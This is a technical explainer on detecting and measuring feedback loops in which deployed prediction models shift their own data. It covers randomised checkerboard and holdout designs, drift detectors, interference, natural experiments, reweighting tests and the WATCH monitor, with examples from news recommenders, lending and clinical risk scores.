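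A regular cycle is a bigger problem than a single event. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that alternates between two policies every hour. The platform then uses the same policy from 8 to 9 a.m. every day, so the morning peak can look like an effect of that policy.

The checkerboard has the same weakness. Suppose trials last 12 hours, and younger visitors see sport every morning and politics every evening. If their interest in sport rises each morning and fades each evening for unrelated reasons, both labels will seem to cause a feedback loop.

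Hu addresses this by making the length of each period random. In one version, the platform rarely switches policies while the previous one may still have an effect, and switches much more often after that. Compared with tossing a coin for each block of fixed length, this lowers the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% in long experiments. That figure applies to estimates of a policy's average effect, and nobody appears to have tried random periods with the checkerboard.

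Effects can also carry over from one trial to the next. If visitors react at once, each trial shows the effect of its own labels. If they take half a trial to react, the delayed effect of the old labels cancels that of the new ones, and the average change is zero. If they take a whole trial, the result has the wrong sign, and a self-fulfilling loop looks self-defeating. A team therefore needs a rough idea of the delay before choosing the trial length.

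Liu and Zhong offer two tools for this problem. The first is a test that ignores the first m periods after a possible switch, where m is the longest time for which an earlier treatment still matters. The second checks the choice of m. Starting with the shortest value, it tests whether treatments more than m periods back still affect the outcome, and it stops at the first value it can't reject. The rejected values give a lower bound on how long carry-over lasts.

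Both Hu and Liu and Zhong assume that carry-over eventually ends. Feedback may violate this assumption, because visitors who join a site may stay for years. In the checkerboard simulation, carry-over never ends, because a cluster keeps any weight it gains. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) warns that a pause between treatments may not remove effects that work through lasting changes in people, and suggests measuring the changed characteristics again before the next treatment. For the checkerboard, this means recording the mix of visitors at the start of every trial, as the second step already does.

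### ADWIN and DDM on the same loops

Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested two standard detectors: ADWIN, which looks for a change in a recent average, and DDM, which looks for a rise in the error rate. Both monitored a classifier that made all the predictions. When the classifier guessed at random, neither detector reliably found anything, because random guesses did not set off a loop. With the classifier that splits cases at zero, ADWIN detected the loop at every strength except the lowest and did better than the checkerboard, but DDM failed every time.

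DDM failed because the loop made the classifier more accurate. At the start, both classes are about equally common on each side of zero, so the classifier is wrong about half the time. As the loop fills each side with the expected class, the error rate falls. The lowest rate that DDM has stored falls with it, so the current rate never rises far enough above that minimum to trigger an alarm. Any monitor that reacts only to rising error will miss a self-fulfilling loop of this kind, however strong the loop is.

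The checkerboard is still needed despite ADWIN's result, because ADWIN would also raise an alarm about ordinary drift. A team also can't easily verify an ADWIN alarm. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that real data streams rarely come with a record of when drift occurred, and that better accuracy after an alarm doesn't show that the alarm was right. Detectors that raise more alarms tend to perform better up to a point, probably because each alarm prompts retraining on recent data. It makes sense to run ADWIN continuously, because it disturbs nobody, and to impose predictions only when the team needs to know the cause of the drift.

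### Real datasets with simulated feedback

Three further tests used records of water quality (3,276 rows), loan applications (4,269 rows) and credit-card transactions (284,807 rows). The rows were real, but the simulator created the feedback by making some rows more likely to reappear. On the water and loan data, the checkerboard detected nearly every loop except the weakest.

These results are less impressive than they look because the feedback loop is unrealistically strong. The starting weights in each dataset add up to 1, compared with about 100 in the main simulations, so the same σ has a much larger effect. At σ = 0.1, a loan application that received the right label once would go from being drawn one time in 4,269 to about one time in 11, a far larger increase than any real lender would see.

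On the credit-card data, the method failed for both classes at every strength. Only 0.172% of the transactions were fraudulent, so before any feedback about one window of 100 cases in six would contain fraud. The share of correct fraud predictions therefore stays at zero most of the time, and the share of correct "legitimate" predictions stays near 100%. Larger windows would help, but a window with 50 expected frauds would need about 29,000 transactions, and each trial needs two such windows. The default settings are therefore unsuitable for many of the systems where feedback matters most, including fraud detection and the diagnosis of rare diseases.

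### What the test costs

Each region gets each label half the time, so about half of the imposed predictions are wrong, however common each class is. If the live model is 90% accurate, sending a quarter of cases to the checkerboard adds about ten errors per 100 cases. When the live model itself causes a strong feedback loop, three-quarters of cases may have to go to the checkerboard, which adds about 30 errors per 100 cases.

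These errors are also worse than those caused by small noise, which mostly reverses borderline decisions. Under the checkerboard, a lender would refuse loans to excellent applicants and grant them to hopeless ones for weeks at a time. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that a team needs another method where this is infeasible or unethical. A news site or a shop could probably run a short test without serious harm, but a hospital could not.

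Gower-Winter and Krempl's random-prediction test is a partial successor to the checkerboard and avoids several of its problems. It assigns each case a prediction by coin toss and compares the outcomes of the two groups. The groups run side by side, so ordinary drift affects both equally. The test also needs no deployed model, so a team can run it before saturation sets in.

Gower-Winter and Krempl compared the random-prediction test with an earlier method by Adam and colleagues, which checks whether a deployed model's true-positive rate (the share of positive cases it identifies) has changed since training. The random-prediction test detected feedback more often and more consistently with a tenth of the data. In these simulations, only wrong predictions changed outcomes, so an accurate deployed model produced very little change for the earlier method to detect. The comparison is inexact because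 Gower-Winter and Krempl could not obtain the original code and rebuilt the earlier method from its description.

The random-prediction test does not replace the checkerboard, because it only detects whether a prediction changes the outcome of the same case. It would miss a loop that changes who turns up next. It can also miss effects that go in opposite directions for different people and cancel out. Gower-Winter and colleagues had yet to try the checkerboard in a practical setting. The random-prediction test has detected one real effect in logs from a live site, the tiny influence of an item's position on clicks in the fashion site's men's section.

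### Classifiers that resist the shift

If retraining is slow or labels arrive late, a team might prefer a model that tolerates self-caused shift. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) propose GDAN, a system trained on labelled data from before the shift and from the shift's first step. One network learns features that look the same in both datasets, and a classifier uses them to predict the label. A generator network turns the features back into data resembling the pre-shift data, so that an old model can still use it.

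GDAN was tested on credit records with a simulated shift. At each step, some features moved a fixed distance in a direction set by the deployed model. The table shows accuracy when that direction stayed the same.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never retrained | 71.5% | 67.9% | 63.2% |
| Original model on data mapped back by GDAN | 72.7% | 71.8% | 67.5% |
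| GDAN's own classifier | 76.0% | 71.9% | 56.8% |
| Model retrained at every step | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

GDAN's classifier did best at first, then became worse than doing nothing. Part of its early lead may come from comparing a neural network with logistic regression, a simpler model. Mapping the data back gave a smaller but more lasting benefit.

When the team retrained the deployed model at every step, the direction of the shift changed too, and the accuracy of GDAN's classifier fell to 64.3% by step 5 and 51.6% by step 10. Makowski and colleagues conclude that retraining less often may make self-caused shift easier to handle, because the direction of the shift is then steadier. But retraining at every step still gave the best long-run accuracy whenever fresh labels were available. The experiments included no ordinary drift, and GDAN has to learn the direction of the shift from a single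 step.

A resistant classifier also does not stop the loop. In the experiment with a steady direction, the average distance between the current and the original data grew tenfold over the ten steps, from 0.107 to 1.067. After GDAN mapped the data back, the distance at step 10 was only 0.285. A team using such a system should therefore monitor the raw inputs, because the mapped data would hide most of the shift.

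## Comparing with a group that does not receive the model's output

To measure how far the data have moved since launch, a team needs cases that never received the model's output. Adding noise to predictions can't measure this, because it only shows how the data respond to a slightly higher or lower output. In a holdout design, the team withholds the output from a randomly chosen share of cases, leaves everything else unchanged, and follows both groups for at least as long as the feedback loop takes to act. The same people should stay in the holdout throughout.

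The team can still run the model on the holdout group and store the scores without showing them to anyone, which lets it compare people with equal scores inside and outside the group. In a hospital, however, the records would contain warnings that nobody acts on. Proposals for medical holdouts avoid this by not computing scores for those patients.

### Subtracting ordinary drift

Suppose a news site launches a recommender when 10% of its readers read mostly political stories. The holdout keeps seeing a front page that editors choose. A year later, the share is 14% among readers who get recommendations and 11% in the holdout. An election would have affected both groups, so the holdout's one-point rise estimates ordinary drift, and the other three points are self-caused. A team that only compared exposed readers before and after launch would have attributed all four points to the recommender.

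Chance also creates differences between the groups. Random assignment makes them alike at launch apart from chance, so the estimate of self-caused shift is simply the difference between the final rates. With n₁ exposed readers and n₀ in the holdout, its standard error is

√(0.14 × 0.86/n₁ + 0.11 × 0.89/n₀).

| Exposed readers | Readers in the holdout | 95% confidence interval for the self-caused shift |
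|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | −1.1 to 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 to 5.9 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.1 to 3.9 points |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 to 5.0 points |
| 95,000 | 5,000 | 2.1 to 3.9 points |

The precision of the comparison depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so a large site can learn a lot from a 5% holdout. The estimate of ordinary drift depends on the holdout alone. If a team holds out 1,000 of 20,000 readers, the interval for ordinary drift runs from about −1 to 3 points, even when the team measured the earlier rate on everyone.

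For rates of 11% and 14%, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives a minimum of about 934 readers per group, but an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,900 per group. They use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with the number of cases a team has available. Near a rate of 11%, a test with 10,000 cases per group would usually miss a difference of less than 0.9 percentage points.

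### Why untreated cases are no substitute

Many teams already have cases on which nobody acted, such as patients who received a low score and no treatment, but these cases are not a randomly chosen holdout. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out that clinicians are likely to select high-risk patients for treatment, which leaves mostly low-risk patients untreated.

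Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a 30% risk of an emergency, the other 900 have a 2% risk, and treatment halves the risk. Without the model's risk score, doctors recognise and treat 20 of the 100, and 4.5% of all patients have an emergency. With the score, doctors treat all 100, and the rate falls to 3.3%. But the rate among the 900 untreated patients is 2%, so a team that used them as its holdout would wrongly conclude that the score did harm.

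A true holdout receives ordinary care, which includes whatever treatment doctors would have given anyway. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, consider whether a team could reconstruct this from its records. With x for a patient's recorded features and a for the treatment,

P(outcome | x, no score) = Σₐ P(outcome | x, a) × P(a | x, no score).

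The team could estimate the last term by asking doctors what they would do without a score. The term before it is harder to estimate because of a lack of overlap. If doctors who see the score always treat patients of a certain kind, the records contain no untreated patients of that kind. Doctors also respond to things the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks, and a score may change how much weight they give these things. Treated patients with features x may then differ from the patients with the same features whom doctors would have treated without the score.

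Patients whose doctors never adopted the score can serve as a natural holdout if the patients and their doctors' practice are typical. More generally, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) advises teams to state in causal terms what a monitor should detect, because this determines whether existing records are enough or the team needs an experiment.

### Why retraining on affected data goes wrong

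*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. The score shows that a certain drug raises the risk, so doctors take patients off it, and fewer of them need emergency care. If the hospital then fits a new score to the original prescriptions and the later outcomes, the new score will underestimate the drug's danger. Once the new score replaces the old one, doctors lose the warning that was keeping admissions down.

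The first score, ρ₀, estimates E[Y | X], the risk of outcome Y for a patient with features X. The second estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], that risk after doctors have seen and acted on ρ₀. The second score may be accurate for the conditions that produced its training data, but those conditions end when the hospital removes ρ₀.

Repeated retraining can make the scores swing back and forth. Suppose some patients have a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score, giving full treatment at 50%. The first score is 50%, so these patients get full treatment, and the next score for similar patients is 10%. Later scores are 42%, 16% and 37%, and they eventually settle at 28%. Such patients then receive about half the full treatment and have a 28% risk, although full treatment would reduce it to 10%.

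If doctors respond more sharply to the score, it can alternate between two values forever, as in the example from Perdomo and colleagues. Liley and colleagues prove that this happens when, near the balance point, raising the score by one point lowers the resulting risk by at least one point. They also show that measured performance can fall from one release to the next even though the fitting method has improved, so a hospital might reject the better model. Retraining on everyone is safe if nobody acts on the score, for example when doctors use it only to tell patients their prognosis.

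### How large the holdout should be

Training the new score only on a holdout avoids this bias, since nobody in the holdout was treated because of the old score. A larger holdout makes the new score more accurate, but more people go without a score in the meantime. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost for N people, n of them held out, as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average loss per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average loss per person with a score trained on n people. Loss could be measured by the number of people who fall ill. If more data always improve the score, but by less and less, and a well-trained score is better than none, the total loss has a single minimum. At that point, holding out one more person adds as much loss as the slightly better score prevents among everyone who will receive it. If the gap between k₂(n) and its limit is proportional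 to 1/n, the best holdout size grows with √N, so a population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large.

A worked example uses ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers this risk but has slight risks too, so doctors prescribe it only to women at high risk. The example assumes 80,000 pregnancies a year, an update every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women with the highest scores. Of the 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the best number to hold out is 10,271, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which assumes less about how accuracy improves with more data, gives 13,313.

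The choice between these sizes hardly matters, because the expected numbers of cases are 8,172 and 8,164. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring towards a holdout that is too large, since the number of cases can rise much faster below the best size than above it. By their figures, going without the score would cause about 32 extra cases among the 10,271 women. If no one received a score, there would be about 1,200 more cases in total than under this plan.

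These figures are rough. The original ASPRE data were not available, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used synthetic data to estimate the gain in accuracy. Their formula also overstates the benefit of aspirin, because it leaves treated women with 37% of their original risk, whereas about 63% remained in the trial they cite.

A holdout of the best size for retraining may be too small for measuring feedback. In the ASPRE example, the score changes the rate of pre-eclampsia by about 0.3 percentage points, which is roughly the margin of error with 10,271 women held out. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, about 19,000 women would have to be held out. Monitoring also needs a holdout throughout the five years. For retraining, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would hold out about one pregnancy in eight during the final year, just before each update, so that the data are recent.

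Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, the total cost of never updating, or of retraining on everyone, grows at least in proportion to N. With a holdout and increasingly frequent updates, it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). The proof assumes that risks keep drifting and that a score's benefit depends directly on its accuracy, and it does not model long-term effects of treatment. The result supports using holdouts in large populations but doesn't establish whether a single small hospital should use one.

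### When the model also affects the holdout

The subtraction works only if the model's output doesn't affect the holdout. Suppose exposed readers of the news site share political stories with friends in the holdout. If this sharing caused the holdout's entire one-point rise, there was no ordinary drift, and the self-caused shift is four points, not three. Statisticians call it *interference* when the treatment of one case affects the outcome of another. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives similar examples, such as users who buy products they heard about from friends in the treatment group.

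Interference can also occur without any contact between people. A recommender's holdout group still needs recommendations, so it often gets an older algorithm. If the older algorithm keeps learning from everyone's clicks, it learns partly from the new algorithm's users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. They studied a large recommender that boosted recently published content in some countries but not in others. In the countries without the boost, viewing of recent content rose more where tastes overlapped more with those in the boosted countries. This suggests that the boost's effect spread through the shared training data, although they acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

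In both examples, interference makes the groups more alike, so the comparison understates the loop's effect. Competition between the groups makes the comparison overstate it. If a hospital has a fixed number of follow-up appointments and gives more of them to patients with high scores, patients in the holdout wait longer. This worsens their outcomes, so the score looks more beneficial than it is.

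Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured such an overstatement on Airbnb. They grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same searches. In a quarter of these clusters, they randomly assigned each listing to a higher or a lower guest fee, and in the rest they assigned whole clusters to one fee or the other. The listing-by-listing comparison gave an estimated loss of 0.207 bookings per listing from the higher fee, in units that conceal the true numbers. They attribute 32.6% of this estimate to interference, since guests who avoid a more expensive listing may book a cheaper one in the other group. A second experiment, on Airbnb's algorithm for suggesting prices to hosts, put the share at 54%, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

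Doctors can contaminate a medical holdout by learning which patients the score tends to flag and treating similar patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that each doctor see only patients with scores or only patients without them.

### Randomising clusters, regions or time blocks

To reduce interference, a team can assign people who affect each other to the same group.

| What the team randomises | Interference that remains | Cost |
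|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | All of it | None in precision |
| Clusters, such as hospitals or groups of friends | Links between clusters | Wider confidence intervals |
| Regions or countries | Trade, travel and shared content | Few units, which may differ from the start |
| Time blocks | Effects carried over from the previous block | One unit per block, and everyone loses the output at once |

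In a simplified model by Brennan and colleagues, where each algorithm's data help both algorithms equally, the remaining bias is proportional to the share of influence between users that crosses cluster boundaries. If 30% of that influence crosses boundaries, 30% of the bias remains.

The loss of precision can be large because people in the same cluster tend to resemble each other. For clusters of m people, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. Suppose r is only 1% and 20,000 people belong to 20 clusters of 1,000. The variance is then 11 times as large, and the interval for the three-point effect widens from 2.1–3.9 points to roughly 0–6. With 200 clusters of 100, the interval would be about 1.7–4.3. Smaller clusters give better precision but usually leave more links between the groups.

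Time blocks avoid interference between people treated differently at the same moment, but the effects of a slow feedback loop carry over into the next block, as with the checkerboard. Brennan and colleagues add that these designs expose a large share of traffic to the change for short periods, which made them unattractive for a recommender like the one they studied.

If the problem is shared training data, the team can train each algorithm only on its own group's data. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, shared data inflated an algorithm's take-up rate almost tenfold in the worst cases. Separating the data reduced the bias more than clustering did, but it left each algorithm with less to learn from, which is especially harmful to an algorithm that serves a small holdout. One remedy is to compare two groups of equal size and leave the remaining users out of the analysis. Brennan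 and colleagues note that the team should not remove every feedback loop, because an algorithm's learning from its own users is part of what the comparison should measure.

### The ethics of withholding a score

A medical holdout denies some patients a score that the hospital believes is useful, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that not having a holdout is unethical in many settings, because the score would then become inaccurate for everyone. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) conclude that a hospital violates at least one ethical principle whether it never updates the score, retrains it on affected data or uses a holdout. James Liley and Louis Aslett co-wrote both papers and the earlier one on retraining, so the case for medical holdouts comes largely from one group of researchers.

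Doctors may randomise patients when the profession does not know which treatment is better, a state called *equipoise*. This usual justification for randomised trials does not apply to withholding a score already in use, because a hospital keeps using a score that it expects to help. Chislett and colleagues allow that equipoise may exist when a score is first deployed. A holdout is therefore easiest to defend at launch. It is also most informative then, because feedback has had little time to alter the data.

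Chislett and colleagues compare two models. SPARRA predicts the risk of emergency hospital admission within a year for patients in Scotland. General practitioners can see the scores, but these are only a small part of what they consider, so withholding one would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, and a missed warning could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout for the sepsis model a gross violation of research ethics even with consent, because the patients are too vulnerable to give it freely. But an inaccurate sepsis score is also more dangerous than an inaccurate SPARRA score, so the sepsis model has a greater need for reliable updating, even though a holdout is harder to justify for it.

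They recommend judging each model separately and involving clinicians and patients in the decision. They think a hospital may be able to justify a holdout without consent if the predicted outcome will not cause immediate serious harm and the patients are not in a vulnerable state. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise planning how to update a score before deploying it.

Other ways of choosing the holdout ease some of the ethical problems but introduce biases:

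- **Voluntary holdouts** respect patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other people, so a score retrained on them may serve some groups badly. If the team randomises among volunteers, it can still measure the feedback loop correctly for people like them.
- **Cluster holdouts** give everyone at a hospital the same care. They also create a "postcode lottery" between hospitals, and a few hospitals may not represent the whole population.
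- **Rotating holdouts** share the burden, but people who enter the holdout may still be affected by earlier scores. Rotation should work best when these effects fade quickly. There appears to be no published test of it for this purpose.

With a staged launch, everyone eventually receives the score. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that gave primary care practices a model for predicting emergency admissions. It used a *stepped-wedge* design, a staged launch in which practices start at different, randomly chosen times, and those still waiting serve as the holdout. The comparison ends once the last practice has started, so a staged launch can't measure a feedback loop that takes longer than the launch.

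## Separating the causes of a shift without a new experiment

Regulators may forbid a lender to randomise interest rates, and a hospital may refuse to withhold a model's score. The team must then rely on the records it already keeps. It can still use them to estimate the effect of a model's output if similar cases received different outputs for reasons unrelated to their outcomes. Launch schedules, new releases, breakdowns and cut-offs sometimes create such differences unintentionally. Statisticians call these situations *natural experiments*.

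### Natural experiments

| Event | Comparison | Assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered launch | Change at sites with the model, and change over the same months at sites still waiting | Without the model, both would have changed equally | Did both change equally before the launch? |
| Version change | Cases whose output changed at the release, and cases whose output did not | Nothing else on that date affected the two groups differently | Is there a similar gap on dates without a release? |
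| Outage | Cases that arrived during the outage, and cases just before and after it | The outage did not depend on who was arriving | Were the inputs and the traffic normal? |
| Score threshold | Cases just above the cut-off, and cases just below it | Outcomes would otherwise vary smoothly with the score | Do cases bunch on one side of the cut-off? |
| Rollback | Data before and after the team withdraws the model | The shift would otherwise have continued | Did sites that kept the model behave differently? |

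Suppose a lender introduces a scoring model at its northern branches in January and at its southern branches in July. From January to July, the share of applicants with several credit lines rises from 20% to 29% in the north and from 24% to 27% in the south. The south's three-point rise estimates ordinary drift, so the model's estimated effect in the north is the other six points. If the north's share had already been rising by two points more than the south's every half-year, that estimate would fall to four. Comparing earlier trends matters because managers tend to launch first where they expect the most benefit, whereas a stepped-wedge trial randomizes the order.

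The north is a poor comparison for the south's launch in July because applicants in the north may still be adapting to the score. If the share then rises by nine points in the south and seven in the north, the lender would attribute only two points of the south's rise to the score.

A new release changes the output for some cases but not others. To find out which, the team runs both versions on every case from before and after the release. If version 15 lowers the predicted risk of renters but not of homeowners, the lender can compare how the two groups' default rates changed. This comparison can mislead because teams often release a new version in response to a shift in the data, and whatever caused that shift may still be affecting the data.

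Outages give a cleaner comparison, but only a brief one. If a recommender fails for six hours and the site shows everyone the same list, the team can see how clicks change, but readers' interests won't return to their old state in that time. Outages caused by heavy traffic are also less reliable for comparison, because the people who visit during a surge may differ from the usual visitors.

A decision threshold provides evidence about cause for as long as it is in use. Suppose the lender charges 9% interest below a predicted default risk of 15%, and 14% above it. Among 1,000 borrowers just below the cut-off, 13% default, and among 1,000 just above it, 18% do. The two groups had almost the same predicted risk, so the higher rate probably caused most of the five-point difference (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.2 points). The result applies only to borrowers near the cut-off. It also becomes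 unreliable once applicants have learned the rule, since those who get just under 15% may be better organised than those who don't.

### Why a rollback can mislead

If a shift disappears after the team withdraws the model, that is some evidence that the model caused it. But teams usually withdraw a model when its metrics are at their worst, and some of those metrics would have recovered anyway.

The model may have caused a shift even if the shift remains after a rollback. People who gave up on a speech recogniser will not return just because the company has restored the old version, and crime records collected under a biased patrol schedule stay in the database. Suppose a recommender has raised the share of readers who prefer political stories from 10% to 14%, and half of the remaining increase fades every two years after the rollback. Six months later, the share would still be 13.4%. With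 1,000 readers in each sample, the standard error of the change is 1.5 points, so the team could not distinguish this slow recovery from no recovery.

The team should therefore write down beforehand how quickly it expects each kind of effect to fade. It should also check that the older version it is rolling back to was not itself trained on affected data, because such a version would continue the loop.

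### Predicting from predictions

Natural experiments use a small part of the records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when a team can use all of them. Their method, *predicting from predictions*, trains a second model to predict the outcome from two inputs: the features of a case and the prediction that people actually received. The aim is to learn

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for cases with features x if someone set the prediction to ŷ. A team that knew this function could estimate the effects of a new model before deploying it, by inserting the new model's predictions.

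Omitting the served prediction from a model's inputs can increase its error after a new model is deployed. Suppose the outcome is a function of the features plus α times the served prediction. A model trained only on the features learns this sum under the old deployed model's predictions. When a new model replaces the old one, the expected squared error of the features-only model rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the old and new models' predictions. With α = 0.5 and a root-mean-square difference of 0.2, the increase is 0.01.

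However, including the prediction can increase the second model's errors if the deployed model is deterministic. The records then lack overlap, since cases with the same features always get the same prediction, and the second model can't separate the effect of the features from that of the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed this with US census data on income, to which they added a simulated effect of predictions. Even with 200,000 cases, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and none of it to the features. When they switched to a very different deployed model, the second model made larger errors than a model that ignored predictions.

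They prove that the effect can be recovered under any of three conditions.

The simplest way to separate the causes is to use existing randomness, either in the output, such as added noise, or in the decisions based on it. Errors in the features can also help if the team knows how they arise. For example, two equally able students may get different admission-test scores by luck, and so receive different predictions.

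An analyst can also separate the effect of the features from the effect of the prediction if the deployed model is known to be more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. In the earlier lending example, the outcome was 2x + 0.5ŷ, and the two effects were inseparable because the model predicted ŷ = 2x. If the model predicts ŷ = 2x + x² instead, the outcome is 3x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect of x is a straight line can conclude that the x² term came from the prediction, and that the prediction's effect is 0.5.

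The last condition is that the output takes only a few distinct values, such as "approve" and "refuse". The outcome then jumps where the output changes, as it does at the lender's threshold. To extend the result to cases far from the jump, the analyst must assume that the prediction has the same effect for all feature values.

Only randomness provides overlap. The other two conditions replace it with an assumption about the shape of the direct effect, and the records can't confirm that assumption. The data would look the same if default risk followed 3x + 0.5x² and the prediction had no effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect the direct effect to share the model's quirks. This seems right, but an accurate model is also trained to follow the main pattern in the outcomes, so much of its output will resemble the direct effect.

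When a condition held in their simulations, the second model did as well as one trained on data from the new deployment, and small amounts of noise were enough. With 5,000 cases, its errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old one's, so they recommend changing a deployed model in small steps. The method also assumes that predictions do not change the features and that one person's prediction does not affect another's outcome. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the difficulty of identifying these effects from observational data an important obstacle in practice.

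### Testing what an expected change leaves unexplained

When the team knows what change its system should cause, it can adjust the reference data for that change and monitor only the remaining shift.

Suppose a bank's model decides who receives loan offers. Half of the borrowers have been new customers, with a default rate of 10%, and half existing ones, with a rate of 4%, for a total of 7%. A new version will raise the share of new customers to three-quarters. The weight for each kind of customer is its expected share divided by its old share:

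w(new) = 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and w(existing) = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

With these weights, the reference data give an expected default rate of 8.5%. A rate of 8.6% after the launch would be no cause for alarm, although an ordinary monitor might react to the rise from 7%. A rate of 11% would leave 2.5 points that the bank's expected change in mix doesn't explain. The model might still have caused them in another way, such as by encouraging new customers to borrow too much.

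What the test can show depends on where the weights come from. The bank derived its weights from its own policy, so a change in the mix for any other reason would still be visible after weighting. If it had estimated the weights from the new applications, they would have corrected for every change in the mix, including one caused by a recession.

Before relying on such weights, the team should confirm that they fit. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, describes a way to do this without labels. The team chooses in advance the quantities that matter, such as the share of new customers and their average income, and how large an error it can tolerate in each. As applications arrive, the method calculates a confidence interval for each quantity, and these intervals stay valid however often the team checks them. The method confirms the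 weights once every interval lies within its tolerance. If any quantity is actually out of tolerance, the probability that the method ever confirms the weights stays below a chosen limit.

Choi also describes a cruder monitor, which multiplies the weights of all incoming cases. In the bank's example, each new customer multiplies the running product by 1.5 and each existing customer halves it. If three-quarters of applicants are new customers, the product typically passes 100 after about 35 applications. But the product grows in the long run whenever new customers make up more than 63% of applicants, so growth shows only that the weights fit the incoming cases better than no weights would.

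Neither check can establish that customers with the same features still default at the same rate. The team needs some new labels for that. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a test that compares the model's errors on a small labelled sample with its reweighted errors on the old data. A significant difference means that the weights are wrong or that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out either problem, because the test may miss some changes. For example, if it compares absolute errors, predictions could go from five points too high to five points too low without affecting the result.

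### WATCH

*WATCH* makes this kind of comparison continuously. It uses a conformal test martingale, the betting monitor that ranks each new score among reference scores, but weights the ranking. The score is usually the size of the model's error, so computing it requires a label for every case.

An ordinary conformal p-value counts each reference case equally, while WATCH weights case i in proportion to w(xᵢ), the estimated ratio of the new input density to the old one. Suppose the bank has 100 reference loans, half of them to new customers. Two loans to existing customers and ten to new ones had errors at least as large as the latest loan's. Leaving aside the latest loan, the ordinary p-value is 12/100 = 12%. With the bank's weights of 0.5 for existing customers and 1.5 for new ones, it is (2 × 0.5 + 10 × 1.5)/100 = 16%. The weighted p-value is higher because the bank now lends more to new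 customers, whose behaviour is harder to predict, so large errors are less surprising.

WATCH begins without weights. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone, and when it detects a change, WATCH starts training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The classifier's output provides the weights. The two monitors together give a diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis | How the bank's model could cause it |
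|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, absorbed by the weights | More offers go to new customers |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct | Offers go to people unlike any earlier customer |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift | Higher interest rates cause defaults |

The diagnosis does not identify the cause of a shift, and it can also be wrong about the kind of shift. When the hypothetical lender's applicants all switch to Oxford shoes, both the inputs and their relation to repayment change. Both monitors would probably raise an alarm, and WATCH would diagnose an extreme covariate shift. A poor classifier can also make the diagnosis wrong. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm when logistic regression could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, but not when a neural network estimated the weights well enough.

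WATCH is mainly meant to avoid needless alarms, and the experiments suggest that it does. On records of US medical spending, the model's prediction intervals still met their target of containing 90% of outcomes after the mix of people changed. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. On photographs with added brightness, WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe of three levels.

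The next table gives the average number of cases before an alarm under concept shift, with false alarms limited to 1%. The last column is for a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often outcomes fall outside the prediction intervals.

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking missed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
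| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights made almost no difference here, so WATCH's speed comes from betting on ranked errors. Its advantage shrinks under a weaker guarantee that limits only the average frequency of false alarms. Under that guarantee, WATCH took 156 cases to detect the shift in the bicycle data, and the corresponding version of the rival method took 154.

The paper's central theorem is that if the weights are exactly right, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, which limits false alarms. The first four versions omitted a necessary assumption, which the fifth adds. Under this assumption, called *bag sufficiency*, each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The authors found the omission while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review their proofs.

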